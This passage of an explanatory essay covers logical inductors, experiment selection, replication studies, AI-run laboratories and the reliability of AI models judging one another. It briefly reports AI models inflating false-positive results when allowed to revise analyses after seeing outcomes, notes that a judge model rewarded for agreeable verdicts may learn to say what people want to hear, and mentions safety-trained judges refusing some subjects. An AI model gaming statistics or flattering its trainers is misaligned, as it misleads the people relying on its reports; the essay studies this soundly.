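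A logical inductor can't run experiments, just as it can't choose which theorems to prove. Its traders' orders never affect the deductive process, so a trader who would profit from an early proof can't request one.

### What choosing is worth

In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment with the highest *expected information gain*. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define this as the expected drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a claim with probability p, the entropy in bits is

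−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 at 80%, 0.47 at 90% and zero at 100%.

Suppose one of eight bottles is spoiled, and a test shows whether a mixture contains anything from the spoiled bottle. The uncertainty is 3 bits. Testing a single bottle removes 0.54 bits on average, while testing a mixture of four removes 1 bit. Halving the candidates with each test finds the spoiled bottle in three tests, while testing one bottle at a time takes 4.4 on average.

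Cost can change which experiment is best. A trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty about a claim at even odds, and one that is right 90% of the time removes 0.53 bits. If the better trial costs three times as much, the same money buys three of the cheaper ones, which together remove 0.59 bits if their errors are independent, but only 0.28 bits if all three make the same errors.

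These calculations rely on the experimenter's model of the situation, and Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the model fits reality. Suppose two of the eight bottles are spoiled, one in each half, but the experimenter believes that only one is. The first test finds spoilage in the first half, the next two locate the spoiled bottle there, and the experimenter becomes certain that the other seven are fine. Each test was the most informative one available under the model, but opening bottles at random would eventually have revealed the second spoiled one.

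### How often a positive result is right

Most experiments produce a statistic, and someone has to decide what it implies about the claim. By a common convention, a result is positive, or *statistically significant*, if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. An experiment's *power* is the probability that it gives a positive result when the effect is real.

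Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Positive once | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Positive twice | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |

If a deductive process listed every hypothesis with a positive result as a fact, it would permanently add 45 falsehoods along with 80 truths. Listing the statistics themselves would be safer, as with any other fallible report.

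The 97% holds only if the two experiments err independently. A failed repeat doesn't settle the claim either. If the second experiment also has 80% power, a hypothesis with one positive and one negative result still has a 27% chance of being true.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

An experimenter who can choose what to test can often also choose how to analyze it, and may do so after seeing the results. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven AI models, giving each ten rounds to revise its analysis after seeing the estimated effect. The treatment had no effect in these experiments, but the models reported a significant one 11.1% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from the method. That false-positive rate would lower the share of positive results that are right in our example from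 64% to 44%.

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose revealing the data in batches. The model has to commit to its analysis of a batch before seeing that batch's outcomes, and may use those outcomes only to improve its analysis of later batches. This puts the model in the position of a trader, who has to place an order before the sentence is settled. False positives fell to 6.8%, about the same as the 7.5% for analyses chosen before the models had seen any outcomes, and no data was wasted.

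Human researchers face the same temptation, and journals add to it by preferring positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found that 2,747 of 3,066 claims in 200 papers, or 90%, were significant. Even if every hypothesis were true, experiments with 80% power would give positive results only 80% of the time. Many negative results must therefore have gone unpublished, unless the experiments were unusually powerful.

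This filter also exaggerates effects. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.10. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to count as significant, so every study that passes the filter reports an effect at least twice as large as the true one.

### Repeating published experiments

Researchers have estimated how many published results are wrong by repeating many experiments. In psychology, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies and reported in 2015 that 36% gave a significant result in the original direction. A cancer biology project planned to repeat 193 experiments but had completed only 50 by 2021, partly because the original papers left out necessary details.

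Two larger efforts published their results in 2026. SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Its replication teams drew claims at random from 54 journals, had their plans reviewed in advance and used large samples. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 56 laboratories repeated experiments that used one of three common methods, with up to three laboratories on each experiment (*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 2026).

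| Project | Experiments repeated | Share replicated | Change in the typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | 36% | About half as large |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 46% of effects, on most of five criteria | 85% smaller |
| SCORE (2026) | 274 claims from 164 papers | 49% of papers, 55% of claims | Correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 |
| Brazilian initiative (2026) | 45 experiments, with 90 valid repeats | 20% to 44%, depending on the criterion | Difference between groups fell from 80% to 8% |

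In the example of the 1,000 hypotheses, 53% of the positive results would replicate, which is close to SCORE's figures. Other combinations of assumptions give the same rate, so the match doesn't show that 10% of the hypotheses researchers test are true.

The share of findings that replicate depends heavily on what counts as success. SCORE's researchers applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the new study's margin of error, so a repeat that finds a much larger effect can count as a failure. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself.

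Researchers may also disagree about whether they are testing the same claim. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to measure Americans' political behavior. A team repeating the study today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. Each choice relies on a different bridging statement to connect the new data to the old claim.

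A repeat may also fail because of a problem with the repeat itself. In Brazil, a committee that hadn't seen the results rejected 53 of the 143 repeats, mostly because the laboratories had departed from the plan, measured the wrong unit or used too small a sample. In many of the remaining repeats, the results varied more than planned, which made real effects harder to detect. Even so, the original results differed from the repeats about 1.2 times as much as the repeats differed from one another, so the original experiments were probably part of the problem.

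The Brazilian initiative also had 70 researchers predict which experiments would replicate. The correlation between their predictions and the strength of the new evidence was 0.46. Specialists can partly anticipate the outcome, as traders do, though far from reliably.

### How long mistakes last

SCORE's replications appeared 7 to 17 years after the original papers, and the Brazilian ones 8 to 28 years after. A failed replication also leaves the original paper in print, and only a retraction formally withdraws it.

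Retractions are quicker on average but cover only a small share of wrong results. In 2013 Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang studied 2,047 retracted papers in the medical database PubMed and found an average delay of 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was 50 months for papers from 2002 or earlier and 24 months for later ones. Part of this drop may only reflect that the slowest retractions of newer papers had not happened yet. In one of the best-known cases, *The Lancet* took until 2010 to retract a 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism.

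### From seconds to years

The time an experiment takes depends mostly on its subject.

| Experiment | Time |
|---|---|
| Running a short program | Less than a second |
| Measuring how a droplet sits on a surface, with a robot | About a minute |
| Mixing dyes to match a color, with a robot | At least five minutes per attempt |
| Running a chemical reaction in an automated flow system | About five hours per experiment |
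| Making protein from cell extracts, with a robot | About 20 hours per batch |
| Confirming that a cancer drug works | A median of 3.1 years |

Running a program or simulation quickly settles questions about the program or simulation itself, but someone still has to show that a simulation behaves like what it represents. Automated laboratories test the real material, and AI models now direct some of them. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed and measured dyes for more than 24 hours without human help. A language model choosing the mixtures seemed to need fewer attempts than a standard statistical method.

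*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a much larger project. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks tested 29,527 of them in six months. The cost fell from $698 per gram, the best published figure, to $422. OpenAI notes that at this speed the price of the ingredients becomes the main limit.

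That is about 160 mixtures a day, but GPT-5 received the results in six rounds, so it could apply what it had learned to a new round only five times. People also contributed to the gains. Between rounds, they improved the cell extract and the DNA, and before the fourth round they gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

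The result also depends on the container. The $422 mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per liter in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates the robots used for screening, probably because less oxygen reached it there. The team therefore retested the best mixtures in tubes. Retesting also guards against luck, since measurement error probably made the best of thousands of results look better than it was.

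In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent set up and supervise experiments while a statistical program chose most of the conditions. In five days and 23 experiments, the agent raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59%. In another project, it noticed that a measurement had failed partway through and corrected the problem. But Möller and colleagues also cite a search for a catalyst in which a language model tried only a narrow range of mixtures and made reasoning errors that went unnoticed until a person checked. Human experts, also limited to 160 experiments, found a better catalyst.

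An AI that chooses experiments may not learn from their results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) tested this by replacing the real results with random ones, and the language models chose experiments just as well. Their success must have come from what they already knew, so the experiments were settling claims without correcting the models' beliefs.

Newer models seem to do better. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) had models search for genes that affect a cell in a particular way, and every model did worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had succeeded. A smaller system trained to use such feedback still outperformed them. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no clear advantage from giving a model repeated feedback instead of asking it for a single recommendation, but could not rule one out.

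### When the subject changes before the answer arrives

Some experiments take so long that their subject has changed by the time they finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that resembles the steps of making a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

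In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI. The researchers had expected about 40% and 19% to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result doesn't show that AI made no difference. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

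Whether a difference is statistically significant can also depend on which participants the researchers count. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, and the difference narrowly missed significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% and 63% succeeded, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues report both analyses and had registered the main one in advance.

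The trial began on June 26, 2025, with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Most of the sessions were already over when GPT-5 came out on August 7, and newer models had replaced the ones in the trial by the time the paper appeared on February 18, 2026. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors in analyzing DNA sequences, which was one of the main things the participants' models got wrong. They therefore caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

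A larger trial would have given a clearer answer, but probably later. The models had scored very well on written biology tests. If strong test scores keep overstating how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, the size of the gap found in this trial could inform judgements about later models, though only another trial can show whether the gap has stayed the same.

### Experiments on the five measures

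| Measure | Figures for experiments |
|---|---|
| Settlement delay | About a minute for a robot's droplet measurement; nearly eight months from the start of the beginners' trial to publication |
| Settlement density | About 160 mixtures a day in the protein project, but only six rounds of results in six months |
| Coverage | SCORE completed replications for 164 of the 3,900 papers it had sampled, or 4% |
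| Settlement error | 36% of positive results wrong in the worked example; about half of SCORE's claims failed to replicate |
| Selection | 90% of the claims in published papers positive; the Brazilian initiative left out experiments that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat |

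## Later and stronger models as judges of earlier beliefs

Some claims can't be tested by experiment and have no date on which the answer will appear. Suppose a country is choosing between two plans for its power grid, and today's best AI model assigns a 70% probability to plan A being better. The country picks plan A, so nobody will see how plan B would have turned out, but a more capable model might still be able to work out which plan was better. People could record the forecast now and agree that in ten years the model most trusted at that time will assess the question and assign its own probability. Instead of a date, they could set a test that a model must pass before it may judge. Today's model would be trained to predict that later model's probability.

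The Brier score works unchanged when the later model's verdict is a probability v. A forecast of p then scores (p − v)². The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p is the average of the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. A model that assigns equal probability to verdicts of 90% and 40% should forecast 65%.

A future model's first verdict is ten years away, so developers would have to practise on older claims, for example by having a 2026 model judge claims that a 2023 model made. Whether the judge is a future model or a current one, today's model learns to predict its verdicts. Today's model's beliefs improve only if those verdicts are closer to the truth than the beliefs already were.

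### What an inductor believes about its own later prices

A logical inductor already defers to a later judge, namely itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about this. The simplest, *no expected net update*, concerns a quickly written sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and a deferral function such as f(n) = 2n. As n grows, the difference between the two sides of

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

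goes to zero. Eₙ is the average that the inductor expects on day n. It comes from the prices of sentences such as "φₙ will cost more than 60 cents on day 2n", which are claims about the output of a program, like many others the inductor prices. If the inductor thinks the later price is equally likely to be 90 or 40 cents, it prices φₙ at about 65 cents today. At 50 cents, a trader could buy now and expect to resell for 15 cents more on average.

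The *self-trust* theorem concerns what the inductor believes if it supposes that its later price will be high. For any threshold p,

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × I] ≳ p × Eₙ[I].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The term I is 0 if the price on day f(n) is at most p, rises gradually to 1 as the price increases over a small margin above p, and stays at 1 for higher prices. The sign ≳ means that for large n the left side is not noticeably smaller than the right.

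Suppose p is 90% and the inductor assigns a 30% probability to the later price being clearly above 90 cents. The right side is then 27%, so the inductor must assign a probability of at least about 27% to the price ending up that high and φₙ being true. Dividing by 30% gives the probability of φₙ conditional on the high later price, which is at least about 90%. Today's price can still be far below 90 cents, because a high later price is unlikely.

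The gradual rise in I is needed for sentences about the inductor's own prices. Let φₙ be the sentence "this sentence will cost less than 50 cents on day f(n)". If the price on day f(n) is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false. An inductor that supposes such a price should therefore give the sentence a probability of about 0, so a rule requiring at least 50% would be wrong.

Traders buy this sentence when its price is below 50 cents and sell it when the price is above. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Conditional on the later price being exactly 50 cents, the inductor gives the sentence a probability near 0. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of about 50%. Because I is nearly 0 for prices barely above the threshold, these cases get almost no weight, and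 the theorem still holds.

### Why self-trust does not extend to another model

Self-trust relates a logical inductor's current prices to its later prices. Both depend on the same deductive process, and the property holds even if that process lists falsehoods. If the process lists the verdicts of a source that accepts whatever sounds convincing, the inductor learns to predict that convincing-sounding claims will later be priced at a dollar, and it trusts that later price.

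An inductor at one hospital might have "the patient took the pill" on its list, while an inductor at another has "the patient did not take the pill". Both would satisfy the self-trust theorem, though one would become certain of a falsehood. If self-trust were also a reason to trust other inductors, each would have to defer to a price that contradicts its own list.

The essay *local trust*, on deferring to experts, applies nearly the same inequality to another person's estimates. You *totally trust* an expert about some quantity if learning that the expert's estimate is at least t would make your own estimate at least t, and likewise for "at most t". This is equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you about that quantity, by any reasonable measure of accuracy. The inequality is a theorem for an inductor and its own later prices, but you need some other reason to think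 it holds for an expert.

You can trust an expert in this sense without adopting the expert's exact probabilities. In the essay's example, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learned that Alice, a good forecaster, was 75% sure of rain, you would become 70% sure, because you consider her slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather decide whether to take an umbrella using her probability than your own 40%. Trust can also be limited to one subject. The essay contrasts a weather service's forecasts of rain with its hypothetical forecasts of Nvidia's share price in ten years, which you should probably ignore.

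An inductor could learn how far to trust another model, M, if its list contained reports such as "M judged claim 12 to be true". If M is nearly always right about arithmetic, traders who bet on its arithmetic verdicts profit each time a proof confirms one. For claims that only M ever judges, no trader profits from distinguishing M's correct verdicts from its mistakes. The inductor can then rely only on M's record on claims that something else settled.

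A language model's successor is a different model in this sense, even if it has the same name. Its developers may have trained it on different data with different rewards, and no traders keep its answers in line with its predecessor's. Whether it deserves trust therefore depends on the evidence.

### How well models judge each other's answers

One clear advantage of the proposal is that the judge will usually be stronger than the model it judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judges caught weak models' mistakes more often than strong models' mistakes.

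*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar asymmetry in judges trained to pick the correct one of two answers. The weaker group of models, which were older or smaller, had solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the stronger group, which were newer or larger, had solved 42% to 50%. Every judge trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers assessed the weaker group's about as well as judges trained on those weaker answers, and sometimes better. If this pattern holds, a judge trained in ten years could still assess today's answers, although a judge trained today will soon be out of date.

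A judge also needs to be able to answer the question. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judged answers considerably better when they could answer the question correctly themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's skill at solving problems steadily improved its verdicts only on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, extra skill helped only above a certain threshold, and using GPT-4o to filter out wrong answers gave little more benefit than using a model with 7 billion parameters.

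Judges below the threshold tend to approve almost everything. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians spend over 500 hours marking each step of 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems, then tested 29 models as checkers. GPT-5 did best, averaging 90% over correct and flawed solutions. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Its approval was therefore very weak evidence that a step was correct, although it would have looked like an excellent judge in a test on correct proofs alone.

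Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the percentages are out of date. The threshold matters more for the proposal, because people would send a later model the claims that today's models and experts can't settle, and nobody can be sure in advance that the later model will be above the threshold for those claims. All four studies also had to use questions with known answers in order to score the judges.

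### Judges who make the same mistakes

One might hope to make up for an unreliable judge by asking several and taking a majority vote. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%.

If all five judges make identical errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which every judge is wrong about the same 10% of claims and the rest of their errors are independent.

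| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared blind spot of 10% | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 80% |

When judges share a blind spot, the first few extra judges help a good deal and the rest hardly at all. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes the same kind of limit for answers that must pass a series of checks. It recommends testing a checker on real mistakes from the model being checked. A checker can spot deliberately inserted errors very well and still miss the ones that a similar model tends to make.

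*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent real judges are by giving the same questions to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three tests, a judge had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, it had to pick the more likely of two explanations. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

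| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72% | 72% | 94% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78% | 84% | 92% | 2.4 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 89% | 91% | 96% | 2.5 |

The last column comes from a standard formula for correlated data. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, they carry about as much information as

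k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. In the first test c was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed in that test, they were right only 91% of the time. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panels and independent ones.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, and if 55 people out of 100 choose one answer, nine models that choose another aren't clearly wrong. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the gap in the first test. Human annotators were also much more independent than the models, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

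Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%, although some agreement beyond that is natural because some wrong options are more tempting. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

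A judge overrates weaker models when it shares their errors. Suppose a later model answers 90% of the questions correctly and an earlier one answers 70% correctly, all of them among the 90%. Both are wrong on the remaining 10%, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions. The judge marks these shared answers as correct, so it gives the earlier model a score of 76% instead of 70%. Training on its judgments would reinforce the two models' shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation whenever a model judged weaker ones. They also found that judges underrated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong itself.

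The link with accuracy partly favors the proposal, since a strong judge should share fewer errors with a weak model than with another strong one. But it also means that the best future models may be poor checks on one another. Having one model review another's verdicts may not help much either, since *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found such second-level judges largely ineffective.

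### Whether more capable models are more reliable

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how well it judges. In Kohli's first test, Qwen3-32B did best and was wrong 28% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each wrong 32% of the time, and GPT-4o was wrong 35% of the time, almost exactly as often as its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. On the second set of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best.

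Ability mattered more on the competition problems that Pandit and colleagues used. In judging whole solutions, GPT-5 scored well above GPT-5-Mini (82%) and GPT-4.1 (59%). But two of OpenAI's open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, both scored 84%. The smaller one was much worse at finding the first mistake (46% against 64%), so it apparently often judged correctly that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

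A judge's reliability also depends on whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Suppose two judges each answer 70 of 100 claims correctly and don't know the other 30. The first guesses on 20 of those, gets them all wrong, and declines the rest, so 20 of its 90 verdicts (22%) are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on 2 and declines the rest, so 2 of its 72 verdicts (about 3%) are wrong.

A more capable model can still judge wrongly because of errors in its training. If people reward it for verdicts they agree with, it may learn to give the verdicts they want to hear. For example, if its trainers shared a mistaken belief about the power grid, its verdict could repeat that belief.

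Some capable models won't judge certain subjects. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* warns against using models trained to avoid harmful content as judges of such content, because they may refuse. Developers would therefore have to test each new judge on the subjects it will judge.

### New evidence or only a new opinion

A later model can be very useful without anyone trusting its judgement, if it provides evidence that others can check. The automated resolvers that Bosse and colleagues tested were newer models than many of the forecasters they could score, but they got most answers right because they could look up what had happened. Likewise, nobody has to trust a model that finds a formal proof, because Lean can check the proof.

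*HALLMARK* (2026) illustrates the difference between checking a claim and asking for another opinion. It tested how well language models detect invented references in scientific papers. Similar models made correlated errors, so combining them added little, and in one comparison two models missed the same 30 invented references. Looking up the titles in a database might catch them. A more capable model without access to the database would still have to guess whether an unfamiliar paper exists.

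Verdicts that show people where to look fall between evidence and opinion. The AI audit of Browning and colleagues' formal theorem statements produced such verdicts, since a mathematician can read a flagged line and see whether the complaint is right. A more capable model helps here even though the evidence is old, because finding a mistake can take much more skill than confirming it.

In ten years, the later model could judge the power grid plans using records of blackouts and costs under plan A, and perhaps results from countries that chose something like plan B. Other people could check all of this evidence, but the model would still have to use its own judgement to infer what plan B would have done in this country. Training today's model to predict that judgement would be much like betting on a later price that no outcome ever corrects.

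People could therefore ask the judge to report its findings separately from its conclusion. A deductive process could list each finding that someone had checked, but list the conclusion only as something the model said. Some evidence will be gone after ten years, however capable the judge is. If nobody recorded whether a patient took a pill, a model in ten years may have no more evidence than the nurse did.

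### Later models on the five measures

| Measure | Figures for model judges |
|---|---|
| Settlement delay | Ten years in the power-grid example, and no known date if people wait for a model that passes a test |
| Settlement density | As many verdicts as people will pay for, but nine judges gave only about 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on each question |
| Coverage | Almost any claim that people can put into words, if an opinion counts as settlement; otherwise only claims on which the later model finds evidence that others can check |
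| Settlement error | 11% to 28% for a majority of nine judges in Kohli's tests, with many errors shared |
| Selection | Error rates known only for questions with known answers, while the proposal is meant for questions without them |

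## What a logical inductor believes about claims that are never settled

Some claims are never settled, whatever sources a learner uses. In mathematics these include independent sentences, which the background theory can neither prove nor refute. A logical inductor still assigns them probabilities, and by the convergence theorem each probability approaches a limit, although no proof or disproof ever corrects it.

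### Why the price stays away from 0 and 1

The non-dogmatism theorem states that P∞(φ) > 0 if the theory doesn't refute φ, and P∞(φ) < 1 if the theory doesn't prove φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the first half with a trader that starts with one dollar. When a share of φ costs less than 50 cents, the trader spends 50 cents and gets at least one share. It spends the next 25 cents when the price falls below 25 cents, the next 12.5 cents when the price falls below 12.5 cents, and so on.

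| Purchases so far | Total spent (dollars) | Net value if φ is false | Net value if φ is true (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.875 | +2.125 |
| 10 | 0.999 | −0.999 | +9.001 |

If the price of φ went to zero, the trader would buy more and more shares without ever spending more than its one-dollar budget. The theory doesn't refute φ, so there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gain would therefore be unbounded, and the trader would exploit the market. A second trader that buys "not φ" in the same way keeps the limiting price of φ below a dollar.

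These traders never collect a payout. Their profit is only possible, but it counts because the deductive process never rules out the worlds in which φ is true. In most of the earlier proofs, the process made a profit certain by ruling worlds out.

The theorem concerns the limit, so the price can still be extreme on particular days. An inductor might be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but would eventually correct this. A reasoner whose price for φ had reached zero could not sensibly adopt φ as a new axiom later, because conditioning on φ requires dividing by its price.

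The *Occam bounds* make the margin more precise. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. For each inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every independent sentence φ,

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

The argument is like the one for the universal semimeasure, with a trader that divides one dollar among all sentences. The trader sets aside 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, so simpler sentences get more money and their prices can't fall as low as those of complex ones.

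The bounds exclude very little. If C were one half and φ took 20 bits to specify, the limit could lie anywhere between about 0.00005% and 99.99995%.

A theory can also need infinitely many axioms, and giving each one a positive probability doesn't guarantee a positive probability that all of them are true. If the axioms were independent and each had probability 1/2, the first 20 would all be true with probability of about one in a million, and the probability that all of them are true would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor gives positive probability to all the axioms being true at once, for any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate.

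### What coherence leaves open

The limiting prices must also be coherent. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes coherent probabilities as a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to assign truth values. For an independent sentence, some of these assignments make it true and others make it false, and coherence doesn't fix their weights.

Logical inductors can disagree about a claim that is never settled. For example, suppose the deductive process never mentions "coin 1 landed heads" or "coin 2 landed heads". The limiting prices of the four possible results add up to a dollar, so at least one result, say two heads, has a limiting price of 25 cents or less.

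We can build a second market for a single claim, A. Its price for any sentence is the first market's price for the same sentence with A replaced by "both coins landed heads". Any trader who could exploit the second market could exploit the first by placing the matching bets, so the second market is also a logical inductor. Its limiting price for A is at most 25 cents. Replacing A with the negation of "both coins landed heads" gives a third inductor, whose limiting price for A is at least 75 cents. With ten coins, the same construction produces limits below a tenth of a cent and above 99.9 cents. The Occam bounds permit this because C can differ between inductors.

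In the algorithm, part of the difference comes from how much money each trader starts with. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, restate the algorithm to make this choice explicit. Whoever builds the inductor supplies a list of traders and a starting endowment for each, and the endowments can be any amounts with a finite total. When the process settles a sentence, the traders on the wrong side lose their stakes, so the starting endowments matter less and less. The process never settles an independent sentence, so a large endowment for the traders who favor it can permanently influence its price.

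The choice of which proofs to show a reasoner can also affect its beliefs. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* concerns reasoners that, unlike logical inductors, update by conditioning on each proof they see. Someone can push such a reasoner's probability for a statement arbitrarily far up or down by carefully choosing which valid proofs to show it. The essay compares this to the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into finitely many pieces that are reassembled into two balls of the same size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, and learning about it may make people doubt the axiom. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a reasoner that resists this manipulation because its probabilities stay within bounds and converge whatever the order of the proofs. A logical inductor's prices also converge for any order of proofs, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that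 different orders lead to the same limit.

### When the unsettled claim has a definite answer

Mathematicians disagree about whether every independent sentence is true or false. The usual example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. If it has no truth value, an arbitrary limiting price for it does no obvious harm. But other independent sentences are about whether a given program ever stops, which seems to be a matter of fact.

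Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let the claim for day n be that no proof of at most f(n) symbols from the axioms of Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these claims is a theorem, because it can be proved by checking finitely many proofs. Provability induction then implies that the inductor's price on day n for that day's claim approaches a dollar as n grows. The same holds for stronger theories, such as standard set theory, if they are consistent.

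A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do equally well on this test. But a logical inductor can also learn to distrust inconsistent theories before their contradictions are found. For any sequence of inconsistent theories that can be generated quickly, it learns to distrust the nth one by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction in that theory is extremely long.

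But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, never approaches a dollar. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove this sentence, so non-dogmatism keeps the limit of the price below a dollar. In some plausible worlds, there is a proof of a contradiction whose length is a "non-standard" number, larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. The deductive process never lists anything that rules such numbers out.

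Conditioning a logical inductor on "Peano arithmetic is consistent" gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic with that sentence added as an axiom. The new inductor is certain of the sentence. But the enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the inductor is still uncertain whether that theory is consistent.

Other programs that run forever lead to the same result. For any quickly generated sequence of such programs and any computable f, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n goes to zero. But if the theory can't prove that a particular program runs forever, the price of "this program halts" has a positive limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say the inductor puts these programs in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that halt after an enormously long time.

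How much this matters depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether a program will stop within a billion years can ask exactly that, and the inductor's remaining doubt about whether it ever stops makes no difference. A mathematician who wants to know whether the program ever stops gets a probability that may depend more on how the inductor was built than on the program.

### Believing a law from its instances

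"No proof ends in a contradiction" is a law with infinitely many instances, each of which a computer can check. We might hope that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true law confirmed would approach certainty about it. The *Gaifman condition* builds this hope into the probabilities:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

Limiting prices violate this condition. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for the law about contradictions, the right side is 1 and the left side is less than 1.

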